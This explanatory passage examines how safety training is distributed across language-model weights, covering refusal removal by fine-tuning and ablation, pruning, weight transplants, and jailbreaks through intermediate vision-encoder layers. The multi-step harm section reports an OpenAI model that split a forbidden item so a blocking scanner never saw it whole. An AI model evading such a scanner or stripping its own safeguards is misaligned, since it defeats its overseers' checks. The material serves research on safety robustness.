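The software tests accuracy by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D, so it gets an answer even from a model inclined to refuse.

The team tested models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families and removed their refusals in several ways. One method was to fine-tune each model on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The table gives the biology results for this method, with the gap calculated from the team's accuracy and compliance figures.

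| Model | Accuracy, as released | Compliance, as released | Compliance, fine-tuned | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 3% | 70% | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 51% | 74% | 51% | −0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67% | 75% | 79% | 0.03 |
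| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75% | 43% | 98% | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81% | 20% | 95% | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 84% | 21% | 92% | 0.60 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens with model size, which is the overall trend in both families, though not at every step. The 70-billion-parameter Llama has a smaller gap than the 8-billion-parameter one because it answered more dangerous requests to begin with. The two smallest Qwen models had few refusals to remove, and fine-tuning the smallest seems mainly to have damaged it.

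Larger models' greater knowledge explains only part of the trend. Between the smallest and largest Llama, the score after fine-tuning rises from 0.33 to 0.68. Accuracy rises by about half and compliance by nearly 40%, so much of the increase comes from fine-tuning working better on the larger model. In the Qwen family, the gap also widens because the larger models refused more often before fine-tuning.

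The scores are rough estimates. A model that guessed every multiple-choice answer and complied with every request would score 0.25, although its help would be worthless. A model may also do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless substitutes, which would make its score too high. Both model families date from 2024, so the results are better evidence of the effect of size than of what the strongest open models can do today.

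Accuracy hardly changed in most of the models when they stopped refusing. The original safety training had evidently taught the models to withhold their knowledge but had not removed it. A second method, refusal ablation, needs no training and edits the weights directly to suppress the internal signal associated with refusing. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it raised compliance on biology from 0% to 98%. The quality of that model's answers to harmless trivia questions fell only from 93% to 92%, whereas fine-tuning on the harmful examples cut it to 70%.

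This evidence doesn't favour parameter-level safety clearly enough to support the argument. Dombrowski and colleagues needed only 51 examples to remove trained refusal, which is a form of parameter-level safety. Removing refusals takes an attacker a little more work than leaving out a filter, and people who run the released model unchanged still benefit from its training. But neither safeguard offers much protection against a determined attacker with a copy of the weights. The team didn't test models trained specifically to resist tampering, though they cite research that found such safeguards fairly brittle.

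Refusals can even disappear by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter Llama on 1,000 examples with only safe answers, many of them refusals, and its compliance with dangerous biology requests rose from 0% to 86%. A company that fine-tunes an open model for its own customers could lose its refusals this way without noticing. If the company also runs a filter, fine-tuning the model doesn't change the filter, so output-level safety is more durable than parameter-level safety in this situation.

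The experiment also bears on how much of a model safety training should reach. For every model except the largest Llama, the team's fine-tuning added trainable weights only to the attention blocks. The feed-forward blocks kept their released values, yet most models still lost most of their refusals. So whatever the original safety training did to the feed-forward blocks didn't protect the model once someone changed the attention blocks. Safety training that reaches more of the model might be harder to remove, but testing this would require an attacker to try to undo it.

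### Harm spread over many steps

A filter that judges each command separately may also miss harm that an agent does through a series of commands. Reading a file, copying text and opening a network connection are each harmless alone, but together they can leak a secret.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) documents a case of this problem. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model kept trying where earlier ones had given up, and it found ways around restrictions that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests hadn't covered. In one task, an automated scanner blocked its attempt to reach other systems' private solutions. The model then arranged its next attempt so that the scanner would never receive the forbidden item in one piece, and wrote that it was doing so to get past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that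 each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve, and it suspended access to the model.

False alarms also accumulate over long runs. Suppose a filter wrongly stops 0.1% of harmless steps, which would be a good result for single chat messages. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run of 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A developer who finds this unacceptable has to make the filter more lenient at each step, which means it will miss more harmful steps.

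A defender of filters can answer that the filter should read the whole sequence. OpenAI did this. Its new monitor follows the agent's complete record, looks for signs that the agent is bypassing a limit, and can pause the session until the user reviews it. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and observed no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

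The result is encouraging but hard to measure, because OpenAI gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate and warns that a replay doesn't always lead the model to attempt the same misbehaviour. A monitor for whole sequences also needs more computation than one for single steps. If it reread the full record after each of 1,000 steps, it would read 500,500 steps in total. Reading it after every 50 steps would reduce this to 10,500, but a harmful sequence could then run for up to 49 steps before the next check, and some actions can't be undone. Software can reduce this work somewhat by reusing earlier computation.

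A monitor may miss an attack even with a complete record of one session. Ball and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by Glukhov and colleagues, in which an attacker divides a harmful question into harmless-looking parts and combines the answers afterwards. If the attacker asks each part in a separate session, a monitor that checks one session at a time finds nothing harmful. A trained model has the same difficulty because it also has access only to the current conversation.

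Training has a clearer role when the agent itself chooses the harmful sequence. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. It trained the new model to retain them, and reports that the model then stayed aligned for longer. Such training may prevent an agent from going wrong, whereas a monitor can stop it only after it has begun to. OpenAI describes the behaviour this training produced, but doesn't claim that the training had to change any particular share of the network.

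## What it means for safety training to reach a part

The statement that safety training reached some part of a model can mean at least four things:

- The part was active, meaning that it helped compute the model's output on some of the safety data.
- The part received a non-zero gradient, so changing it slightly would have changed the loss.
- The part's stored value changed.
- The part is now safe, meaning that what it contributes when active no longer helps to produce harmful answers.

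A developer can measure activity, gradients and stored values directly. Safety training aims to make the parts safe, and none of those measurements guarantees that they are.

### A part can change and still be unsafe

Suppose two parts of a model, A and B, each add a number to its score for refusing a harmful request. The probability of refusal is

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a+b)}}.$$

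Before safety training, *a* is −4 and *b* is 1, so the total is −3 and the model refuses about 5% of the time. The loss depends only on the total, so both numbers have the same gradient and each training step raises them equally. Once both have risen by 3, *a* is −1 and *b* is 4, so the total is 3 and the model refuses about 95% of the time.

By this point, part A has been active on every example, received a gradient at every step and changed a lot, yet it still pushes the model towards complying. If an oddly worded prompt activates A but not B, the score is −1 and the model refuses only 27% of the time. More training on the same examples would correct this slowly, because B compensates for A on them and the gradient has fallen to about a twentieth of its maximum. In a mixture-of-experts model, training can also lower the loss by changing which experts the router chooses.

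A part of a model can run on a token without getting a gradient from it. In a layer that replaces negative numbers with zero, a neuron with a negative input outputs zero, so its incoming weights get no gradient from that token. A part that only helps with French spelling, for example, can be safe without any safety training.

Safety is hard to define for very small parts of a model. A developer can test an expert by making the model use it on harmful requests and reading the answers. But a single weight of 0.02 is neither safe nor unsafe on its own, because its effect depends on the numbers it multiplies and on what later layers do with the result.

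### Coverage depends on the unit

As a ratio, coverage is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of parts reached}}{\text{number of parts in the model}}.$$

Software testers use a similar ratio, neuron coverage, to describe how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a network. The ratio depends heavily on which unit is counted. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights in 40 layers, and training changes one weight per layer. Coverage is 100% if a layer counts as reached when anything in it changes, but 0.0000005% if we count individual weights.

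LoRA's additional weights create a different ambiguity. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million, a typical LoRA run might train two thin grids of 4,096 by 8, with 65,536 numbers in total, and add their product to the original. While the original grid stays separate, training has changed none of its weights. If the developer merges the product into it, nearly every weight may change. Coverage then goes from 0% to nearly 100%, even though the model computes the same function before and after the merge, apart from rounding.

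Counting experts raises the question of how much activity is enough. Suppose the safety data contain a million tokens. An expert that the router chooses for 12.5% of them runs 125,000 times. If the router instead chooses an expert with a probability of one in a million for each token, independently, the chance that the expert never runs is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.37.$$

The chance that it runs exactly once is also about 37%, so among experts this rare that count as active, more than half have processed only one token of safety data. Real tokens aren't independent, since neighbouring tokens share a topic and a language. If this expert ran in bursts of ten tokens, with the same average number of uses, the chance that it never ran would be about 90%.

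### Updates that disappear in rounding

A weight can receive a gradient without changing, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 128 values between one power of two and the next. As Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain, the gap between neighbouring values therefore grows with the size of the weight. For a weight *w*,

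$$\text{gap} = 2^{e-7}, \quad \text{where } 2^e \le |w| < 2^{e+1}.$$

A weight of 0.02 lies between 2^−6 and 2^−5, where neighboring bfloat16 values are 2^−13, or about 0.00012, apart. An update of 0.000001 is less than a hundredth of that gap. If the computer stores the weight only in bfloat16, rounding to the nearest value returns it to its previous value. Repeating the update a thousand times makes no difference, because the computer rounds after each one.

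Most training software avoids this loss by keeping a master copy of every weight in 32-bit precision, where the gap near 0.02 is about 0.000000002, small enough to record each update. The software still rounds the weights to bfloat16 for the forward pass, so the model's behaviour doesn't change until the master copy crosses into the next rounding interval. From the middle of an interval, that takes about 61 updates of 0.000001 in the same direction. After 30 such updates, training has changed the master copy but not the rounded weight that the model uses. A developer who then releases only the bfloat16 version discards those partial changes.

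The number format also affects how engineers train. According to *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), updates to a 32-bit master copy can change every weight, while training directly in bfloat16 needs a higher learning rate to offset the updates that rounding removes. If coverage means the share of stored values that changed, two runs with the same data and loss can therefore have very different coverage.

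### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. They studied ten models and seven reinforcement learning algorithms, among which they count direct preference optimisation (DPO) and other forms of preference optimisation. Although every developer had left all the weights free to change, reinforcement learning changed only about 5% to 30% of them, while supervised fine-tuning changed 85% to 94%.

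In the two models examined layer by layer, nearly all the weight matrices (the grids of parameters) had a similar share of changed weights. The exception was layer normalisation, a small component that rescales activations, which hardly changed. Coverage by matrix was therefore close to 100%, even though most individual weights stayed the same.

Although the updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured altered few weights, they averaged more than 99% of the maximum rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns needed to build its rows. The LoRA update described above has a rank of only 8 at most, out of a possible 4,096, even if it alters every weight.

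The team then tested whether the unchanged weights had mattered to training. They returned to the starting model and repeated the full run with the same data and settings, but set the gradient to zero for every weight that had not changed the first time. They did this for DPO and for PRIME, an algorithm that rewards individual steps of reasoning. The restricted models did slightly better than the fully trained ones. With DPO, they averaged 41.9% against 40.3% on five reasoning and knowledge tests, and with PRIME, they scored 72.2% against 69.8% on a mathematics test.

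The final weights also matched closely. Within a tolerance of 0.00001, 94.0% of weights agreed for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. Much of this agreement was automatic, because the full run had also left the frozen weights unchanged. Within a tolerance of 0.0001, all the weights agreed. But the learning rate was only 0.0000005, so a weight that moved by that amount at every step would need 200 steps in one direction to move by 0.0001. Many weights of the untrained model might pass the same comparison. The test scores are better evidence that training the subset was enough, although identifying the subset required a full run. None of the tests measured refusals, so it is unknown whether the result carries over to safety training.

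The choice of tolerance also affects the main finding. Mukherjee and colleagues normally counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. In bfloat16, neighbouring values near 0.001 are only about 0.000008 apart, so a small weight could move to the next value and still count as unchanged. Their appendix repeats the comparison with stricter tolerances:

| Model | Algorithm | Weights changed, tolerance 0.00001 | Weights changed, tolerance 0.00000001 |
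|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 5% | 12% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 19% | 24% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 4% | 28% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 19% | 48% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 31% | 32% |
| Mistral ORPO-alpha | ORPO | 47% | 50% |

The stricter count raises the figure for the Eurus model sevenfold but hardly changes it for DeepSeekMath. The last model falls well outside the 5% to 30% range even with the looser tolerance. Most weights still stayed the same in nearly every case, so the broad finding holds, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

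*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) criticised the fixed tolerance and measured newer models with a test that detects any change in the stored bfloat16 value. In 12 models trained with reinforcement learning, between 8% and 64% of weights had changed. The lowest figure was for a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts per layer. That might be because many experts saw little of the training data, but one model isn't enough to tell.

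### Why so few weights change

Mukherjee and colleagues reported that about 72% of the weights in the PRIME model were never updated, and another 8% received updates that cancelled out. However, they compared saved versions of the model, where an update lost to rounding looks the same as no update.

Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models, with between half a billion and 7 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. Each training step covered about 99% of the weights if coverage means receiving a non-zero gradient, but about 1% if it means a change in the stored bfloat16 value.

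Their explanation starts with Adam, the usual algorithm for turning gradients into updates. Adam divides each weight's recent average gradient by a measure of its typical size, so most updates are about as large as the learning rate, here 0.000003. A weight generally needs an update of about 1/256 of its size to reach a new bfloat16 value in one step. At this learning rate, typically only weights smaller than about 0.0008 can change in one step, and 95% to 98% of the weights in these models are larger.

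Other experiments support this account. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also report that *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the sparsity mostly vanished with 32-bit storage, although task performance didn't improve. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) likewise attributes the pattern to very small updates combined with rounding. It found that plain gradient descent performed competitively while changing far fewer weights than AdamW, a common version of Adam. Unlike plain gradient descent, AdamW takes relatively larger steps for weights whose past gradients were small.

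But rounding doesn't explain everything. Small updates add up in a 32-bit master copy. At a learning rate of 0.000003, 400 steps in the same direction would move a weight by 0.0012, about ten times the gap between neighboring bfloat16 values near 0.02. So if a weight of that size looks unchanged after hundreds of steps, its updates must have been unusually small or have mostly cancelled out.

The changes also recur in the same places. If a random 1% of weights changed at each step, about 27% would have changed after 32 steps. Miahi and Belilovsky found that less than 3% had changed over that many steps once the learning rate had settled, so either the same weights kept changing or many changes reversed. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same starting model with different data and algorithms. In the layer they examined, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either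 of two runs changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. They conclude that the starting model steers updates towards certain regions, and that low precision makes the pattern look sharper than it is.

The number of weights that training changes also depends on the data. Mukherjee and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers changed only about 9% of its weights, while DPO on unfamiliar text changed more than 90%. The difference between supervised and reinforcement learning may therefore come largely from the data. Supervised safety training on refusals written by people could change far more weights than training on refusals the model wrote itself, even if both produced the same behaviour.

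Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, offer a mathematical reason. For each weight, they calculate how sensitive the probabilities of the model's own answers are to a small change in that weight:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log P(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right].$$

This quantity is called the diagonal Fisher information. Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is an answer sampled from the model, and the average runs over both. The team proves that the expected gradient *g* of each weight satisfies

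$$|g_i| \le s\sqrt{F_i},$$

where *s* depends on the training method. In reinforcement learning, *s* measures how much the rewards vary between answers to the same prompt. In supervised fine-tuning, it measures how far the examples differ from what the model would have written, which fits the finding about unfamiliar data.

Many weights have a low *F* because they affect all the likely next words in much the same way. After "She drank a cup of", a weight that raises the scores of drinks in general would raise "tea" and "coffee" by about the same amount, so their relative probabilities would barely change.

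To test whether *F* identifies useful weights, Zhang and colleagues used it to rank the weights of a 1.7-billion-parameter model before training the model on mathematics. Training only the top 0.1% of weights produced 85% of the improvement from full training, and training the top 5% produced 99%. Training random sets of the same size worked substantially less well. The bound applies to the expected gradient at one moment and doesn't predict the total change over a run, but the experiment shows that training with very low coverage can change behaviour a great deal, at least on this task.

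### Full-parameter training

In full-parameter safety training, no weight is frozen. The optimiser can change every weight, but the share it does change can range from about 4%, as in the Eurus model, to more than 90%, as in some supervised runs. Finding out which weights changed requires comparing the model before and after training.

Even that comparison may be a poor guide to behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measure that predicts how much a model forgets of its earlier abilities when it learns a new task. The share of weights that changed did not predict this consistently. The shift in the probabilities of the model's answers on the new task was a better predictor, accounting for about 71% of the variation in forgetting among their language models. Forgetting differs from safety, but the result is a reason to doubt that counting changed weights can substitute for testing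 what the model does.

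## Where safety training takes effect in dense models

Training can change a weight without making refusals depend on it. To find out which weights a dense model needs in order to refuse, researchers remove, freeze or transplant some of them and count the refusals again.

If refusals depend on only a few weights, developers can concentrate on training and checking those, but attackers also have a small target. If refusals depend on weights throughout the network, a small edit is less likely to remove them, but developers will find it hard to repair or protect safety without disturbing everything else the model does. The best-known evidence that refusals depend on few weights dates from 2023 and 2024 and comes from models that are now old, and later experiments have complicated it.

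### Early searches for safety-critical weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, studied Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They gave every weight *w* one importance score for refusing and another for general usefulness. Each score estimates how much the loss *L* would change if someone set that weight to zero:

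$$I(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\,w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right|\,\right].$$

The refusal score is an average over harmful requests paired with the model's own refusals, and the usefulness score is one over ordinary instructions and answers, with no safety-related examples.

Removing the weights with the highest refusal scores stopped the 7-billion-parameter model from refusing, but it also damaged the whole model so badly that its average accuracy on six standard tests fell from 58% to about 35%. Guessing would score about 38%, since the questions have two or four options.

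The team then searched for weights that scored high for refusing but not for usefulness. Removing these weights, less than 3% of the total, raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%, while accuracy stayed above 50%. A fall from 58% to 50% would still remove nearly two-fifths of the model's accuracy above the guessing level. A second method, which removed ranks (the independent patterns that make up a matrix) instead of single weights, reduced accuracy less. In one case the model complied with 71% of plain harmful requests and kept its 58% accuracy. This method needed to remove fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%.

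The 3% includes only weights that the model needs for refusing and can mostly do without otherwise. To refuse a request for help with fraud, a model must first understand it, and Wei and colleagues deliberately excluded weights that are also important for general tasks like understanding requests. The share of the model that produces refusals is therefore larger than 3%.

Freezing the weights that matter most for refusing doesn't reliably preserve refusals either. Wei and colleagues froze these weights and fine-tuned the model on harmless instructions. After 50 examples, the attack success rate was 91% with nothing frozen and 85% with 67% of all weights frozen. Freezing helped substantially only when the fine-tuning was very light. With ten examples, it cut the rate from 53% to 23%. They suggest that fine-tuning may create new routes around the old mechanism. This would also fit the experiment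 by Dombrowski and colleagues, in which training only the attention blocks removed most refusals.

Although Wei and colleagues call single weights "neurons", a neuron normally has many weights. Chen and colleagues examined whole neurons in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) and traced safe behaviour to a small minority of them. Researchers have since made practical use of the idea that safety is concentrated in parts of a model. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) describes a way to edit the weights of safety neurons so that harmful requests in other languages produce activations like those for English ones. The literature review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) covers a method that moves whole safety-critical layers from one model to another. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (2026) builds on Wei and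 colleagues' method to narrow the search for weights where a hardware fault could damage safety.

### A thin layer over intact abilities

Another line of early work asked whether fine-tuning removes an ability or only hides it. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used small models and artificial tasks so they would know what each model had learned. In one experiment, a model learned to count a chosen letter in a string, usually *a*, and fine-tuning then taught it to count *b*. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could count the *a*s and add one. With a low learning rate, it appears to have done something like this. It got worse at reporting the number of *a*s, but removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of that ability. Jain and colleagues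 call such a small addition, built on top of an existing ability, a wrapper.

They found a similar pattern in models that write short children's stories, which they fine-tuned to stop using plot twists. After one form of this training, 12% of a model's stories had a twist, the same as for a control model that had never seen stories with twists. The team then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, 56% of the first model's stories had one, compared with 31% of the control's. Nearly all the published percentages are close to multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may come from as few as 16 stories. The loss is firmer evidence. For the models fine-tuned to stop using twists, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control models never reached.

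Suppressing plot twists in a small model is very different from safety training. But the wrapper account correctly predicts what Dombrowski and colleagues found in much larger models, which kept nearly all their dangerous knowledge when they stopped refusing.

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, examined the mechanism that safety training adds. They used artificial requests that paired a task with an object, as "design" might be paired with "bicycle" or "bomb", and only some pairs were unsafe. They trained small models with supervised fine-tuning, with DPO and with unlearning, which also pushes the model away from harmful answers. They then studied Δ*W*, the change in weights caused by safety training, in the feed-forward blocks of the last two layers.

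The explanation uses the null space of a matrix, which is the set of inputs that the matrix turns into zero. For example, (1, −1) is in the null space of a matrix that adds two numbers. The relevant null space here is that of the transposed matrix, which is the original with its rows and columns swapped. It contains the output directions that the original matrix cannot produce.

Suppose an input consists of two numbers, one for the topic and one for danger. The original weights *W* copy both numbers and leave a third output at zero. Safety training then adds a single weight of 5:

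$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A safe request, (1, 0), still gives (1, 0, 0). An unsafe request, (1, 1), used to give (1, 1, 0) and now gives (1, 1, 5). Later layers can use the third number as a signal to refuse. The original weights could never produce that signal, so it doesn't interfere with anything they do.

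Jain and colleagues found roughly this pattern. The outputs of Δ*W* lay largely in directions that the original weights did not use, much more so than after ordinary fine-tuning. Δ*W* had a strong effect on unsafe requests and almost none on safe ones. When the team added Δ*W* multiplied by a number above 1, the model trained with supervised fine-tuning became harder to jailbreak and still handled safe requests well.

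The account also explains why jailbreaks work. In the example above, a jailbreak would be an unsafe request whose danger number is 0.1, which produces a refusal signal of only 0.5. In the experiments, successful jailbreaks produced activations close to those of safe requests, and Δ*W* barely affected them. The most effective type of jailbreak succeeded 97.2% of the time against a model trained with DPO, and the least effective 31.5%.

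This kind of jailbreak would still work even if every weight had been included in safety training, because the request doesn't trigger the safety mechanism. One type of jailbreak in the study used task words that were missing from the safety data, much as a real attacker might switch to another language. Training more weights on the same examples would not necessarily prevent it, because the gap was in the examples.

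Most of these results come from artificial data. The team repeated some of the analysis on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, using 500 natural-language instructions. The activations for safe and unsafe requests again formed separate clusters after safety training.

### Transplanting weights from a safety-trained model

Removing weights shows which ones a model needs in order to refuse, but not which ones are enough. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, tested which are enough by copying weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. One pair was RealSafe-R1-7B, whose safety training used about 15,000 examples, and the DeepSeek model it was built from. The other pair was based on Llama 3.1 8B.

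For their largest test, Zong and colleagues chose 100 harmful requests that RealSafe refused and the DeepSeek model answered. Copying none of RealSafe's weights into the DeepSeek model should therefore give close to zero refusals, and copying all of them close to 100. They selected 100 harmless requests in a similar way to test for over-refusal, so the last column does not measure how often ordinary users would be wrongly refused.

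| Weights copied from RealSafe | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| All feed-forward blocks | 61 | 33 |
| All attention blocks | 8 | 2 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| Feed-forward blocks of layers 8–11 | 13 | 1 |

The feed-forward blocks, which Zong and colleagues call MLP layers, accounted for far more refusals than the attention blocks (61 versus 8). They also contain several times as many weights, so their advantage per weight is much smaller. The two kinds of block also depend on each other, since the complete RealSafe model refused at least 31 requests that neither hybrid refused.

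The feed-forward weights may hold most of what safety training added, even though fine-tuning only the attention blocks can remove refusals. These findings are compatible because the feed-forward weights work on activations that the attention blocks help to produce.

Zong and colleagues also searched for the most important layers. They divided the feed-forward weights into groups of four layers, copied in the group that restored the most refusals, and then added more groups one at a time. Layers 8–11 came first in all six searches, which covered both model pairs and three sets of harmful requests. In two of the six, however, several groups tied on refusals, and a tie-break that counted other safe answers decided which came first.

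Copying layers 8–11 alone restored only 13 of the 100 refusals, compared with 11 for layers 20–23. Although layers 8–11 are in the first half of the network, copying the second half restored nearly twice as many refusals as copying the first. The pattern reversed in the Llama pair. On one set of 30 requests, copying the first half restored 18 refusals and copying the second half restored none. The evidence supports a modest peak around layers 8–11 rather than a single place where these models store safety.

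The effect of copying one group also depended strongly on which others were copied. On the same 30 requests, copying the Llama pair's eight groups one at a time produced three refusals in total, while copying all eight together produced 21. Adding a group sometimes reduced refusals. Copying six of RealSafe's seven groups produced 24 refusals out of 30, while copying all seven produced 19. On the larger test, the numbers were 64 and 61 out of 100, a difference that could easily be chance. The search also chose its combinations using the same requests on which the team reports the results, so the partial copies probably look better than they are.

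Other evidence points to later layers. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that signals of harm in the activations of Qwen and Gemma models are strongest in late layers, with no peak in the middle. This may not conflict with the finding of Zong and colleagues, who measured which weights could restore refusals, not where a signal was strongest. Weights in the middle of a network could start a signal that later layers strengthen.

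### Safety mixed with everything else

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) present the clearest challenge to the idea of a separate safety region in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They looked for directions instead of individual weights. A direction here is one independent pattern of change across a whole matrix, so it can involve many weights.

One study examined five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. For each model, the study subtracted the weights before alignment training from the weights after it and took the main directions of the difference as candidates for a safety region. It then fine-tuned the aligned model on mathematics problems, harmful answers, or a mixture with 20% harmful data.

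Filtering the candidate directions out of the update from the mixed data reduced harmfulness and mathematical ability together. If these directions were specific to safety, harmfulness should have fallen more. Removing the main directions even reduced mathematical ability more than removing random ones did. When the team instead kept only the main directions of an update, mathematics training improved mathematics more than when they kept random directions, and harmful training made the model more harmful. Changes in the main directions seem to have large effects whatever the training data.

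Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the updates with one another. Harmful fine-tuning reverses some of the effects of alignment, but the two did not appear to use especially similar directions. In the aligned models, the harmful update overlapped most with the mathematics update. In models that the team had trained specifically on safe answers, the safety update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the harmful one. No single layer separated safety from general learning either.

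Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is highly entangled with general learning. This is hard to reconcile with Wei and colleagues' finding that removing a few ranks disabled most refusals without lowering accuracy. Part of the explanation is that Wei and colleagues searched for components that affect refusals but not ordinary answers, while Ponkshe and colleagues started from the largest changes that training had made. Those changes may not include the few that refusals depend on most.

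Their results are therefore good evidence against defences that try to preserve safety by protecting those main directions, but weaker evidence that no separable safety-critical part exists. Dombrowski and colleagues' results for refusal ablation suggest that one does, since that edit removed nearly all of a model's refusals with little other damage. Refusal may draw on much of the network but still fail when one small part is disabled.

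### A route that safety training never used

*Layer-wise Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure that occurs without any change to the weights. It occurs in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, which a language model processes along with the text. The encoder of LLaVA-1.5, one of the three models tested, has 24 layers, and its developers trained the language model on the output of the second-to-last layer. Taking the output of an earlier layer saves time, but the language model then receives numbers unlike those in its training.

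The team paired harmful written requests with harmless pictures and took the encoder's output from different layers. On their own set of 100 combinations, the average attack success rate was 75% for the first eight layers, 70% for the middle eight and 49% for the last eight. On another set, the rates were closer, at 54%, 49% and 49%. The automatic judge also labelled at least one answer from an early layer as harmful because the answer agreed to help, even though it gave no instructions. The early-layer rates may therefore overstate how much useful help an attacker would get.

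As a remedy, Bachu and colleagues trained the language model with reinforcement learning on outputs from the intermediate layers as well. This reduced LLaVA-1.5's average attack success rate across layers on all three sets of requests:

| Test requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The team's 100 combinations | 64.6% | 38.0% |
| Held-out requests from the same collection as the training data | 50.6% | 10.5% |
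| AdvBench requests with everyday photographs | 62.7% | 42.4% |

The improvement was much larger on requests similar to the training data. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures fell only slightly, from 48.7% to 48.2%.

This is the clearest case of safety training leaving something out, though it missed a route through the model rather than a set of weights. The encoder's weights stayed frozen throughout, so its coverage, measured as the share of weights that changed, was zero both before and after the remedy. Measured by activity, the early layers were already covered, because every picture passes through them on its way to the later ones. Neither measure would have shown that the language model had never learned to refuse when it received an early layer's output directly.

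### Whether concentrated safety leaves the rest unsafe

In normal use, a dense model's safety-critical weights always run with the rest of the model, so they can affect every answer even if they make up only 3% of the weights. The other 97% are in one sense unsafe on their own, since Wei and colleagues' models complied with most harmful requests once the critical weights were removed.

Suppose the rest of a model favours a harmful answer over a refusal by 3 points, and a small mechanism adds 8 points to the refusal whenever it recognises a harmful request. The refusal then leads by 5 points, and the probability of refusing is

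$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-5}} \approx 99.3\%.$$

Without the mechanism, the probability of refusing is about 5%. If further training makes the rest of the model neutral between refusing and complying, that probability rises to 50%. With the mechanism working, the same training raises the probability only slightly, to 99.97%.

Training the rest of the model is therefore most useful where the mechanism is likely to fail. In an open-weight model, later fine-tuning can damage the mechanism. In a hosted model, the more likely failure is a jailbreak that the mechanism doesn't detect. Wider training would help there only if the rest of the model learned to detect requests that the mechanism misses.

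Most of the remaining weights probably need no correction because they handle grammar, facts and other general abilities. A few may work against refusals. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered least for refusing, the 7-billion-parameter Llama became slightly more resistant to attacks that manipulate how the software picks tokens. This is a reason to find and fix particular weights, but it doesn't show that safety training has to change all of them.

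Spreading safety through the network wouldn't automatically make it robust either. Ponkshe and colleagues found safety entangled with general learning, yet harmful fine-tuning still raised the smallest Llama's harmfulness from 2.80 to 4.07 on a scale from 1 to 5. Robustness also depends on how the parts combine. Suppose ten parts contribute to a refusal, and an edit to the model has an independent 10% chance of disabling each one. If the refusal needs all ten, it survives only 0.9^10, or about 35%, of such edits. If any one part can produce it alone, it fails only when all ten are disabled, which happens in one of every ten billion edits on average. Zong and colleagues propose training that stores safety more redundantly, which would have to create several mechanisms that can each produce a refusal alone.

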